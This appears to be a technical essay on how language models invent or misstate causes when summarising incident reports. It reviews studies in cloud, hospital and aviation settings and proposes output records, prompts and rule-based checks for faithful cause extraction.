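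The paper gives the example of a chain in which exposure to a virus leads to infection, and infection leads to a positive test. A model could wrongly skip a step by saying that exposure directly causes the positive test, or reverse a link by saying that the positive test causes the infection. The models wrongly claimed a direct link for 40.0% of the pairs connected through an intermediate step, 36.0% of the reversed pairs, and 28.2% of the remaining pairs without a direct link. They could therefore tell to some extent which things were related, but were worse at identifying which one caused the other.

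The models also gave these errors high scores when prompts asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Among the wrong claims with a readable score, 84.6% of the reversed links and 80.8% of the skipped steps scored at least 80. Wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, with an AUROC for separating the two of 0.448 for the larger models and 0.358 for the smaller ones, both worse than chance. Prompts that combined a request for reasoning with worked examples had the highest rate of confident errors.

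Some of the errors may come from the diagrams. Kumar and colleagues point out that each diagram represents one set of expert choices, and that a link missing from it may still be plausible. In a root-cause field, though, a plausible link missing from the source is still an inferred cause. The high confidence scores are also a reason not to use a model's own certainty to decide whether a cause came from the report or from training.

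### Filling every field

A required output format can lead a model to state causes that its source doesn't give. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula told a model to give an event category, a cause category and contributing factors, separated by semicolons. The prompt included the instruction "Only use information from the text", but also "Avoid explanations or comments". It didn't cover reports that contained no cause, so the model could have left that field blank but had no approved way to write that the report gave no cause.

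An explicit option for "none" does not always solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues also tested four models on four of the diagrams, replacing the two yes-or-no questions about each pair with a single choice: A causes B, B causes A, or no direct link. Llama 3.3 70B had been very cautious with the yes-or-no questions and found only 7.6% of the true links. With the three-way choice it found 79.5%, but it also added so many false links that its diagrams were much less accurate overall. In the largest diagram, it chose a causal direction for 91.0% of the pairs that had no direct link, compared with 13.2% for Phi-4.

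Llama's knowledge of the subject was the same in both cases, so the format alone changed how likely it was to name a cause. Two of the three options in the new question were causal, which may have made a causal answer seem more likely to be right. Many root-cause menus have a similar imbalance, with many causes and only one "unknown" entry. Neither study compared a compulsory field with an optional one on the same incident reports, so the size of the effect on real forms is still unknown.

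### Causes in Swiss hospital reports

Denecke and Paula applied their prompt to 10,063 reports from 2006 to 2023 in CIRRNET, the Swiss national network for critical incidents in healthcare. Because such reports often contain sensitive information, they used Gemma 2 9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. One author checked its output for 100 randomly selected reports, and the other reviewed 20 of these. The table shows the results as percentages.

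| Field | Correct | Incomplete | Incorrect | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Cause | 84 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Contributing factors | 72 | 2 | 17 | 9 |

The abstract gives 92% for events and the results section gives 90%, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison. Identifying what happened was easier than identifying why, and contributing factors were the hardest to identify. The study defines these as secondary elements that made the incident more likely or more serious. Reports rarely label them as such, so the model has to interpret the text to find them.

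The 3% in the cause row may understate how often the model invents causes. It is the share of all 100 reports for which the model supplied a cause although the report described none. The relevant denominator is the number of reports that described no cause, which the paper does not give. The model would have invented a cause in a tenth of those reports if there were 30, and in all of them if there were only three.

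In one example, Gemma turned the response to a medication error into a contributing factor. The report records that a patient received oxycodone 10/5 mg instead of Oxynorm 10 mg, then adds "Monitoring of the patient", which probably describes what staff did after noticing the mistake. Gemma gave the cause as human error and listed two contributing factors, the lack of a double-check system and inadequate patient monitoring. The report doesn't mention a double-check system, and nothing in it suggests that the monitoring was inadequate.

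Another report describes a patient who arrived in the operating theatre with jewellery, underwear and another patient's laboratory slip, although the ward had signed a form confirming that everything was in order. Gemma gave the cause as "Human error/Lack of attention to detail". As the contributing factor, it repeated the jewellery, underwear and slip, which are the event itself. "Human error" is a safe guess for almost any incident of this kind, and a safety officer can learn almost nothing from it about why the form was wrong.

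The sample is only 100 reports, so the nine invented factors are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. The paper does not treat the sample as representative, and it tests one small model with one prompt and no examples. Current models may do much better. But the setting is realistic, because hospitals with sensitive reports and little computing power are the ones that would choose a small local model.

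### Predicting a cause that is no longer there

The cloud incident study by Tran and colleagues has much higher error rates because its models had to infer the cause rather than extract it from the text. The researchers removed the cause from each report, had GPT-4.1 summarize the rest, and gave the models this summary and the report's title. They then took 25 incidents from each of five cloud systems and judged three models' 375 predictions by hand.

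| Judgement | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 32 | 33 | 99 |
| Wrong, with made-up facts | 36 | 22 | 26 | 84 |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 20 | 31 | 22 | 73 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 28 | 37 | 38 | 103 |
| Declined to answer | 7 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

Only 7 of the 99 correct predictions matched the reference closely. Another 90 had the right general idea but lacked details, and 2 contained factual errors. The three models were almost equally accurate and differed mainly in the kinds of errors they made. GPT-4.1 produced more fabricated facts than reasoning errors, while Qwen3-32B produced more reasoning errors than fabricated facts.

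The study counted the 16 refusals as incorrect predictions. That is reasonable if the purpose is to help an engineer who is still looking for the cause, since a refusal gives her nothing to investigate. Extraction would need different scoring. If the researchers removed every sign of the cause, the right answer in all 375 cases was "not stated", so only the 16 refusals would be correct, and the 99 successful predictions would be unsupported claims that happened to be true. The models aren't at fault, because the task was to guess, but the study's 26% accuracy doesn't measure how well models extract causes.

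When the cause was missing, the models still offered one in 96% of cases. They refused even less often when asked how engineers had resolved the incident. Of 375 predictions, only 6 were refusals, while 177 were wrong and contained made-up facts. Many incident databases have a corrective-actions field next to the root-cause field, and the corrective-actions field may need the same protection.

The reference answers may not include every cause, because they contain only what each company chose to publish, and the people who labelled them had no contact with the engineers who handled the incidents. Some predictions marked wrong could therefore still describe something that contributed to the failure. The models' training data may also have included some of the public reports, but the authors think this had little influence because accuracy was so low.

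### Why word overlap rewards wrong causes

Researchers often score a predicted cause by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The file upload service failed because of a configuration change." A wrong prediction, "The file upload service failed because of a full disk", shares eight of its ten words with the reference, in the same order. A right one, "An altered setting stopped customers from attaching files", has no word in common with it. ROUGE-L, a standard measure based on the longest sequence of shared words, would give the wrong prediction 0.8, and would give 0 to both the right one and an answer of "Not stated".

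Tran and colleagues found this weakness in their own results. Descriptions of root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible failure and B is the cause. The model's input summary already contains A, so the model can copy A, guess B and still match much of the reference. For the upload outage, the prediction correctly included the failed file uploads but gave a generic backend problem as the cause. It scored well despite missing the configuration change.

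BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words, but it can still give a high score to a prediction that describes the right failure and the wrong cause, because most of the description matches. The eight models in the study had average BERTScores between 77 and 82 out of 100 for their top predictions of the root cause. Three-quarters of the predictions judged by hand were wrong, so it would be a mistake to read those scores as roughly 80% accuracy.

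The same problem affects attempts to improve the predictions. In another test, Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar past incidents when asking for the cause of a new one. BERTScores for root causes rose slightly. The examples may have helped the model find the cause, but they also showed it how engineers at that company phrase their explanations and which causes are common there. Similarity scores can't separate these effects. If all five examples were configuration errors, the model could guess the same cause for the new incident without evidence for it.

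### Invented evidence and forced guesses

A wrong cause is more convincing when it comes with reasons. Riddell and colleagues studied the reasons language models gave for their diagnoses as well as the diagnoses themselves. They used recorded data from two cloud applications with deliberately introduced faults, so the true cause of each failure was known. The models received monitoring alerts and information about how the parts of each application were connected. They had to name three likely faults in order of probability and, for each, give the location, the type, the path by which it spread and a justification. The study tested six open models on 300 faults under different conditions, for 48,000 runs in total.

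Even the most accurate model, Qwen3 32B, included the right fault in the right place among its three hypotheses in only 36% of cases for the simpler application and 9% for the more complex one. Random guessing would have been right in 6% and 0.4% of cases.

To classify the mistakes, the researchers read 170 outputs and listed 16 types of reasoning failure. Five apply directly to incident summaries. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the version of the upload outage source without the cause sentence.

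| Type of failure | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert, log or measurement that is not in the data | "The logs show that the disk was full." |
| Temporal misordering | Proposes a cause that came after its effect | "Uploads failed because engineers switched off the feature." |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that nothing in the data supports | "A database fault made the uploads fail." |
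| Confused provenance | Blames the component where the symptom appeared | "The support page was faulty." |
| Insufficient evidence | Draws a specific conclusion from a general symptom | "Every user was affected, so the server was overloaded." |

GPT-5 then labelled the failures in 3,073 of the models' reasoning records. Two authors checked 30 of its judgements, with a kappa of 0.92. The average record contained about five of the 16 failure types. The most frequent group, on average, was fabricated evidence, insufficient evidence, wrong time order and spurious causes. Some other types better predicted a wrong answer. When a model settled on one explanation too early, or failed to revise it after contrary evidence, it was at least 45% less likely to name the right fault.

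The models were often more accurate without the records of calls between services. These records were long and repetitive, and the models tended to follow them while ignoring other connections, such as which services ran on the same machine. A long incident report may mislead a model in a similar way if most of it describes one component that turned out to be irrelevant.

Requiring three hypotheses also added errors. Each failure had a single cause, so at least two of three different hypotheses had to be wrong. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models seemed to add a second and third explanation even when they had good grounds for only one or two. As a result, records with insufficient evidence or confused provenance were more likely than others to include a correct answer, because the weak reasoning often belonged to an extra hypothesis rather than the correct one. The observation about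 extra explanations comes from reading the records, since the study did not compare requests for one, two and three causes. It is still a good reason to be careful with prompts such as "List the three main causes", which require three entries whether or not the source contains them.

### Results from stronger models

The studies described so far give little information about the strongest commercial models. Riddell and colleagues tested only open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, because companies may not want to send data about their systems to an outside provider. Tran and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 but did not judge its predictions by hand. They did that only for what they call their top three models, and GPT-5.2 had lower BERTScores than GPT-4.1 on all five systems. BERTScore, which rewards wrong causes, may have helped to exclude the newest model from the check that would have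 shown how often it was right.

The study by Saklad and colleagues, in which models reconstructed cause-and-effect diagrams from academic papers, included stronger models. The links proposed by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 had a precision of 0.865 and 0.804, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.5, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.615. The stronger models proposed fewer links that neither the paper nor its diagram supported. The shortfall from perfect precision is not exactly the share of invented causes, because another model scored the links and gave partial credit for approximate matches. All the models missed most of the links in the diagrams and did worse when the text stated causes less explicitly.

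Saklad and colleagues' models proposed too few causal links, while Kumar and colleagues' models proposed too many. Differences in model strength and in the task may each explain part of this. Saklad and colleagues' models worked from a long text and could leave out doubtful links. Kumar and colleagues' models had no text and had to give a verdict on every pair. A compulsory root-cause field combines features of both tasks, because the model has a source but cannot skip the question when the source gives no answer. None of these results measures how often a leading model invents a cause in that situation.

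### From "likely" to a database entry

Models often express a guess as a guess, at least at first. In the upload outage, the model's prediction began by giving "a failure in the file upload functionality" as the root cause, which only restates the symptom. It went on to say that this was "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". The word "likely" and the three alternatives tell an engineer that the cause is still uncertain. Two routine steps are enough to remove both, as in this invented continuation:

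| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | "Uploads failed, likely due to an issue with the backend service, API or database." |
| Summary | "A backend fault caused uploads to fail." |
| Root-cause field | "Backend service" |

The summary shortens the draft by merging the alternatives and dropping "likely". The root-cause field then records only the cause, because it has no place for uncertainty. The model's hypothesis now looks like the engineers' finding. Comparing the field with the summary won't reveal the error, because the two agree. It only shows up when someone checks the original report, which doesn't mention a backend fault.

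The next step is usually to count the entries. Denecke and Paula grouped the causes and contributing factors from all 10,063 Swiss reports into themes, and described a lack of double-checking procedures as a recurring theme. This may well be a real problem in Swiss hospitals, but the model also listed it as a factor for the oxycodone report, which did not mention it. If the rate in the checked sample holds for the whole collection, between about 500 and 1,600 reports have contributing factors that nobody reported. A hospital that introduced a new double-checking procedure because of such counts could not tell how many of the cases its staff had reported and how many the model had added.

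## Deciding what must be kept and what may be called a cause

The prompt for extracting causes from the Swiss hospital reports had no instructions for reports that gave no cause. A specification, written before the model is run, lists the facts a summary must keep, defines what counts as a cause and fixes the form of the answer, including what to write when a report gives no cause. A general request for accuracy can't replace it, and in Peters and Chin-Yee's study such a request made overly broad conclusions more common.

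### The critical-fact list

A list of critical facts starts with the reader. Its author writes down what the reader will decide after reading the summary, then asks which facts could change each decision. Suppose the reader of the outage summary runs a team that files support cases with Google:

| Decision | Critical fact | Entry for the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases to check for missing files | Duration | 18 July 2022, 08:30 to 14:00 US Pacific time |
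| Whether to check everyone's cases or only some | Share of users affected | 100% |
| Whether urgent problems could still have reached Google | What still worked | Creating support cases |
| Whether to rely on attachments again | Remedy | Not stated; engineers switched off the feature while they worked on the problem |

These entries come from the condensed source, which omits how the outage ended. Entries based on Google's full report would give rolling back the configuration change as the remedy. Without a "not stated" option, a model might present the temporary measure as the remedy, and the team would conclude that Google had permanently removed attachments.

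A Google engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs a different list. She needs to know about the load balancer change and why the attachment server couldn't handle it, but she has no cases to check. Kahl and colleagues suspected that using a single prompt for all departments caused some of the omissions in San Diego, and a separate list for each kind of reader addresses that problem.

Each entry should also keep its qualifications, such as the limit to some users that the reference answer in *CloudIR-Bench* left out.

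The table can't cover every important fact. For example, it has no row for a leak of customers' files, which the team would want to know about. The prompt should therefore also ask for any other fact that could change one of the reader's decisions. Models that have learned to judge salience can help find such facts.

### What investigators call a cause

Aviation has the most formal definitions. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation is the accident investigation standard set by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. It defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions, alone or in combination, that led to an accident or incident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Neither term assigns blame. ICAO's guidance for investigators uses "findings" more broadly, for all significant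 conditions, events and circumstances in the accident sequence, so a model that copied every finding into a cause field would include some that caused nothing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concludes an investigation by determining the "probable cause", and often adds what contributed to it. "Probable" is part of the Board's standard wording for its official conclusion, so the statement is a finding, whereas "probable pneumonia" in a doctor's note is a hypothesis. A rule that treated every "probable" as a hedge would downgrade the main conclusion of every NTSB investigation to a hypothesis.

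The US National Patient Safety Foundation's guide *RCA²* (2015) gives investigators five rules for writing causal statements. A statement should show how the cause led to the effect and use specific descriptions instead of vague, negative words. Human errors and violations of procedure need a preceding cause. A failure to act counts as a cause only if someone had a duty to act. By these rules, the entry "Human error/Lack of attention to detail" for the patient who arrived in theatre with jewellery is not an adequate root cause.

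But an investigator can go back to the ward and ask why somebody signed the form. A model has only the report, and if the prompt requires a preceding cause, the model may well invent one. The model should record the cause given in the report, even if the investigation was poor, because finding better causes requires better investigations.

Some safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause. Richard Cook, a physician, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that accidents in complex systems need several faults, none of them enough alone, so it is a mistake to single one out. Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh (2026), in *LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors*, likewise attribute major accidents to interactions between equipment, people and organisations. The Google outage fits this description because the configuration change did harm only when combined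 with a server that wasn't ready to move.

This is a strong objection to asking an investigator for one root cause. It is weaker against extraction, which only records the causes that a source names. It still means that the cause field should accept any number of entries, including none, each with its own status and evidence.

### Rules for recognising a causal statement

Formal definitions still leave many sentences in doubt. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, wrote more detailed rules for three aviation specialists, who marked concepts and causal links in 300 NTSB accident narratives. Several of the rules would work just as well in a prompt:

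- Mentioning a condition does not establish that it contributed.
- An event is not a cause merely because it came first.
- A corrective action is not evidence of a human error.
- Recommendations and statements about what might have happened do not describe events.
- Damage from the accident is not a technical fault that preceded it.

The specialists could not use the NTSB's separate statement of probable cause or their own knowledge of what usually happens in such accidents. The rule on corrective actions covers the error in the Swiss oxycodone report, where Gemma turned "Monitoring of the patient" into a failure to monitor.

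Even with these rules, the specialists often disagreed. Nanyonga and colleagues could compare all three sets of annotations for 232 narratives. The specialists all agreed on whether there was any causal link in only 65% of these narratives (multi-rater kappa of 0.52). An earlier version of the reference had 248 links, and the final one has 467. Some of a model's apparent errors will therefore be matters of judgement. A team that writes its own rules should test them on a few dozen reports before giving them to a model.

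### The output record

The record below has five fields. The table shows them filled in for both versions of the outage source.

| Field | Source with the cause sentence | Source without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Customers could not attach files to support cases | Customers could not attach files to support cases |
| Evidence span | "A configuration change in the load balancer had made the file upload service unreachable." | None |
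| Location | Sentence 4 | Sentences 1–3 searched |
| Cause | Configuration change in the load balancer | Not stated |
| Status of the cause | Finding | Not stated |

The event field records the symptom separately from the cause. Without that field, a model is more likely to restate the symptom as the cause, much as Gemma listed the patient's jewellery as a contributing factor. The switched-off attachment feature belongs in the critical-fact list, under the entry for the remedy.

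The evidence span lets a reader check the cause without rereading the report, and fixed rules can test whether the quotation is genuine. The location matters because the same claim can appear in more than one place. For example, Google's preliminary and final reports both mention the load balancer change, but only the final one presents it as established.

The status field keeps a qualifier such as "likely" from being lost between the draft and the database. Its values can be the categories already distinguished, which are finding, hypothesis, contributing factor, disputed cause, denied cause and no stated cause. "Undetermined" is also worth adding for reports that say investigators looked for the cause and could not find it, because that is a stated conclusion that can be quoted, unlike the absence of any stated cause.

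The model can answer "not stated" when the source doesn't contain the requested information. No single passage can prove an absence, so the location field instead lists the part of the source that the model searched. If the field lists pages 1–12 of a 40-page report, a reader knows that the cause may be on a page the model never received.

Cheng and colleagues propose a longer record for causal evidence that also includes the direction of the causal link, the conditions under which it holds, the model and prompt versions, and a reviewer's decision. These additions are useful in a database kept for years, because a new model may fill in the same field differently.

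### Pipelines for cloud, nuclear and aviation texts

In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, labelled 460 by hand and had six models extract up to ten fields. They asked the models for a root cause only in Microsoft's Azure reports, because Amazon and Google did not disclose detailed causes.

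When the sources don't contain the information for a field, leaving the field out is safer than making a model fill it. But making that decision for a whole company is too coarse, because some of its reports may contain the information. The Google reports in the collection end in 2021, and a year later Google published a detailed cause for the attachment outage. Keeping the field and allowing "not stated" as a value would have worked for reports with or without a cause.

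The models chose the same root-cause category as the annotators for 53% to 74% of the 95 labelled Azure reports. With worked examples in the prompt, the same models gave the correct start time for 95% to 100% of the reports. Classifying a cause is harder than copying a time, and the models had to pick the cause from a fixed list. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that such a list may not fit complex or new kinds of incident.

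Cheng and colleagues worked with 266 safety publications, mainly research papers and technical reports, from nine fields including nuclear power, aviation and health care. Their pipeline gave GPT-5-mini 38 possible links between organisational factors, such as training leading to knowledge, and asked it for passages that supported them, rather than letting it propose causes freely. Each record contained the link, an excerpt and a justification.

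The model returned 1,538 records, and 96.4% of them used a link from the permitted list. The paper notes that this percentage doesn't measure accuracy. Some excerpts were irrelevant or not causal. For example, a reviewer rejected a sentence about the benefits of faster research that the model had used as evidence that policy affects decisions.

One of the accepted examples has a subtler problem. The excerpt is relevant, but the model's justification turns a possibility into a fact. The excerpt says that inclusive training "could help increase" understanding between two groups and "might improve" transparency, but according to the justification, the sentence "explicitly claims" that training improves both. A status field would have given the reviewer a reason to notice the difference.

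The aviation pipeline of Nanyonga and colleagues had eight categories of concepts, including events, human factors and consequences, and two kinds of causal link. The model could leave any list empty, and it had to copy its evidence word for word. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a best F1 of 32.27% for concepts and 6.95% for links. A link counted as correct only if both ends, the direction and the type were right. Qwen3-8B did better, with 51.37% and 34.62%, though only on the first 35 narratives. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the gap between concepts and links is more informative than the scores.

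Two features of the record may be worth changing. First, it stored quotations by category, so readers couldn't always tell which quotation belonged to which concept, and the causal links had no quotations. Second, it defined a contributing factor as a contributory circumstance that fitted no other category. The final reference contains only nine contributing factors in 300 narratives, and the three specialists never all marked one in the same narrative. Attaching a status to each cause would make this leftover category unnecessary.

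Nanyonga and colleagues also describe a pipeline for NTSB reports by Xiang and colleagues, who reported over 95% accuracy for causes in a sample of 50. The two results are not comparable because Xiang and colleagues checked whether the extracted items were right without counting what the models had missed, and their models could read the probable-cause statements. When a report has an official section on causes, telling the model to look there first makes extraction far easier.

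Some systems use safety reports to generate hypothetical causes rather than extract actual ones. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses models to invent accidents so that analysts can consider risks in advance. One version scores a set of causes by how many of its combinations have occurred before with the same outcome. For two causes, it adds the share of single causes with a precedent to the share of pairs with one. If only one cause has a precedent and the pair has none, the score is 1/2 + 0 = 0.5 out of a possible 2.

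This score is reasonable for inventing scenarios, but it would be harmful in a root-cause field because a new kind of failure scores lowest. The system also links each scenario to the most similar real reports, which shows that something comparable has happened. An evidence span instead shows that the claim appears in the source.

### Definitions and examples in the prompt

Chu and colleagues measured what different parts of a prompt contribute, using GPT-3.5 and 150 Amazon reports.

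| Prompt | Overall accuracy | Score for category of user symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Task and output format only | 49.7% | 9.8% |
| With step-by-step instructions | 61.4% | 9.3% |
| With category definitions | 62.4% | 90.0% |
| With two worked examples | 73.6% | 50.2% |
| With all three | 79.2% | 88.9% |

The overall figures are about ten points lower than the mean of the eight fields in the paper, but the gains are similar by either measure. Definitions had by far the largest effect on the symptom category. The step-by-step instructions already listed the permitted categories, so giving the names alone was evidently not enough. Amazon's reports had no root-cause field to test, but "cause" and "contributing factor" are at least as easy to confuse as two kinds of symptom.

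Examples helped the small aviation model even more. A single example raised its F1 for concepts from 3.72% to 30.75%. Much of the gain may come from showing the model the output format, since 71% of the outputs without an example ran until they reached the length limit.

Examples may also influence which fields a model fills in. Nanyonga and colleagues compared a fixed set of four examples with four chosen for their similarity to each narrative. The fixed set contained more human factors and fewer environmental ones. The model's F1 was 16.00% for human factors and 0.51% for environmental factors with the fixed set, and 5.38% and 12.64% with the chosen examples. The study didn't vary the content of the examples separately, so this is only suggestive. If every example in a prompt has a cause, none of them shows "not stated" as an answer, and it is easy to add one that does.

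### Quotations, citations and separate steps

The evidence span goes above the cause in the record because a model writes its output in order, and each part can affect what follows. A model that copies the evidence first can base the cause on that quotation, rather than having to find a quotation to support a cause it has already named. This argument rests on how models work. Neither the cloud study nor the aviation study compared the two orders.

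Asking for a quotation doesn't guarantee a real one. With the fixed examples, only 54% of SmolLM2's quotations appeared word for word in the narrative, and with the chosen ones 59% did. Some of the rest may have been harmless copying errors. A genuine quotation can also fail to support the claim, as with the sentence about faster research.

For a summary, the equivalent method is to attach a citation to every claim. A sentence that gives both the duration and the cause of the outage needs two citations, because the evidence for each is in a different sentence of the source. If a paragraph had only a single citation at the end, readers would have to work out which claims it covers.

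Another approach is to extract the record first and write the summary from it. This fixes the cause and its status before the model writes any prose. However, the extra step can lose facts, as it did in Asgari and colleagues' experiment with short facts. Giving the model both the source and the record when it writes the summary should reduce this risk.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means searching a collection for relevant texts, such as worked examples, and adding them to the prompt. In the aviation study, retrieving similar examples for each narrative raised the F1 for concepts by 0.75 percentage points over the fixed set, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 2.40, so it may have made no difference. It also lowered the share of outputs that met every formatting requirement from 42.7% to 33.3%.

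Retrieved texts can also provide background facts. In the clinical-trial study, Williams added ten research abstracts to each prompt. A program selected them using similarity and a knowledge graph, a database that links publications to the drugs and diseases they mention. Williams instructed the models to use the abstracts only as background. Across 1,800 pairs of summaries, the faithfulness score rose by 0.0130.

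That score is the share of a summary's sentences for which a small checking model found support in the trial record, so the gain is roughly one more supported sentence in 77. The gain is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but with 1,800 pairs even a tiny improvement can be. Unsupported claims were the most common problem in these summaries, and the study's checking scores had almost no correlation with human judgements of them (−0.058 for the main score, on 51 summaries). The result therefore doesn't show that retrieval reduced unsupported claims.

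Background texts can make a summary less faithful to its source. If an abstract mentions a side effect that the trial record lacks, a model may include it, and the claim would be true but unsupported by the record. For incident reports, searching only within the report is safer because it can gather scattered passages about the cause without adding explanations from other sources.

### Fine-tuning on marked errors

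Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models summarised news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the words that were inconsistent with the source. The study compared a baseline trained only on the summaries without marks with three training methods that also used the marked errors.

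Gradient ascent reverses normal training for the marked words, making them less probable. Because the objective depends on the logarithm of the probability, which has no lower limit, training can keep pushing the same words down. When the errors had more than a very small weight, the models got worse and could lose the ability to write coherent text.

Unlikelihood training penalizes a marked word by −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the word's probability. The penalty is 2.30 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, so it becomes small once the model has learned to avoid the word. This probably explains why the method remained stable even when the errors had a weight of 0.7.

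Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on flawed ones. It then adds the changes in the first copy's parameters to the original model and subtracts those in the second. With ε as the weight of the errors:

new model = original + (1 − ε) × changes from good summaries − ε × changes from flawed summaries

On chat conversations, the largest model's consistency score rose from 4.581 out of 5 to 4.641 with gradient ascent, 4.749 with unlikelihood training and 4.760 with task vector negation. GPT-4o both gave these scores and marked the errors, so part of the gain could come from the model learning GPT-4o's preferences. A separate measure also improved, from 0.900 to 0.918 with the first two methods and 0.928 with the third. Huang and colleagues do not settle how reliable the error marks were.

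Task vector negation, the method with the highest score, still made mistakes. In one conversation, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons because she is busy shopping, cooking and cleaning, and he asks her to text him the address. In the summary, Pam also wants help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, and she gives him the address. The training also targeted only unsupported words, so a model could learn to avoid them by including less information. A team that fine-tunes a model this way should check whether omissions increase.

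### Decoding that favours the source

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Decoding uses these probabilities to choose a token. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises the logits of tokens that appear in the source. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any unboosted token by about 2.7.

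The simplest version raises the logits of the source's tokens by the same amount every time. A second version compares the model's predictions with and without the source, and raises those logits more when the predictions differ more. A third also gives larger increases to the tokens that seem most relevant at that point in the text. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the logits, which makes it hard to use with models available only through a company's API.

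Three experts gave the third version a mean faithfulness rating of 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.82 and 4.03 for two earlier decoding methods. The main comparisons don't include ordinary decoding, so they show an advantage over similar methods but not how much any of these methods improves on ordinary decoding.

The method did much worse on questions where the source contradicted what the model learned in training. With Llama 3 8B, it answered at most 35% correctly, while an earlier method that counteracts the model's own knowledge reached 86.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with the experts' ratings, because half of the outputs they rated came from the same set of questions. Faithfulness also matters most when the source contradicts the model's knowledge, for example when a report gives an unusual cause for a familiar failure.

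Favouring the source's words doesn't ensure that the model uses them correctly. For example, "switched off the attachment feature" uses only words from the outage source but is the wrong cause. When the source gives no cause, the method could even make the error more likely, because the right answer is "not stated" and neither word gets a boost unless it appears in the source.

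## Checking the output with fixed rules

A fixed rule is a short program that compares an output with its source and always gives the same result for the same texts. Rules take very little compute, and anyone can trace why a rule rejected an entry. But they compare words, numbers and times, not meanings, so a wrong cause can pass if its wording matches the source.

The rules in this section check the output record, which has fields for the event, evidence span, location, cause and status. If a record has several causes, the rules run once for each cause. Each rule returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown". A rule returns "unknown" when the source lacks something the rule needs, such as the time of an event.

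### Four causes for one outage

The table shows four possible entries for the support outage, all with the status "finding". The source is the version that includes the cause sentence. The second cause comes from the prediction that Tran and colleagues published, and the other entries are fictional.

| Cause | Evidence span |
|---|---|
| Configuration change in the load balancer | "A configuration change in the load balancer had made the file upload service unreachable." |
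| Backend service, API, or database | "customers could create support cases but could not attach files to them" |
| Overload | "The failure affected 100% of users." |
| Uploads failed because the attachment feature was disabled | "Engineers switched off the attachment feature while they worked on the problem." |

All four quotations are genuine, but only the first cause is right.

### Valid fields

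```
valid_fields(record):
    fail if a field is missing
    fail if status is not on the permitted list
    if status is "not stated":
        fail unless cause is "not stated" and span is "none"
    otherwise:
        fail if cause or span is empty
    pass
```

All four entries pass. The rule catches contradictory records, such as one that names a cause but has the status "not stated". It can also reject a category that isn't on a fixed list, but a permitted category may still be wrong, as it often was for the models Chu and colleagues tested.

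A model that always wrote "not stated" would pass this rule and give the later rules nothing to compare. One remedy is to search the source for phrases such as "root cause" and flag any "not stated" record whose source contains them. This also causes false alarms. Four of the updates Google Cloud posted during the outage mention engineers "investigating the root cause", and "not stated" was the right answer that day.

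### Genuine quotations

```
normalise(text):
    put Unicode characters in one standard form
    change capitals to lower case
    make curly quotation marks straight and all dashes alike
    replace each run of spaces or line breaks with one space

span_found(record, source):
    q = normalise(span)
    fail if q has fewer than 2 words or 8 characters
    pass if normalise(source) contains q
    otherwise fail
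```

The normalising steps are among those in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations. The minimum length, from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), stops a model from offering a single common word as evidence.

This rule catches the answer that is true but unsupported by the second version of the source. If a model has memorized Google's public report and quotes the load balancer sentence, the rule fails the entry because the sentence isn't in that version.

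Genuine quotations can also fail the check. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about plants and animals. Its check searched the stored source text for 5.4 million quotations and found 90.12%. Some of the rest were real, but the system had kept their text in a different database column. Others failed because the database added a backslash before every quotation mark. A single field accounted for 37% of failures, so it helps to count failures by field before attributing them to the model.

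Tables and figures cause similar trouble. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared quotations with text extracted from PDF files and accepted quotations that were at least 80% similar to that text. 7.74% of the quotations failed. Lowering the threshold to 70% reduced the share to 6.14%, whereas leaving out evidence from tables and figures reduced it to 1.44%. The paper counts every failure as a hallucination, but some may be errors in extracting the text.

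Approximate matching is risky for checking causes because a missing word can reverse a claim but barely lower the similarity score. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether research papers are new, measures similarity as 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the source reads "The configuration change did not cause the failure" and the model's quotation drops "not". The source has eight words and the quotation has seven, all of which match, so the similarity is 14/15, or 0.93. *OpenNovelty* accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6.

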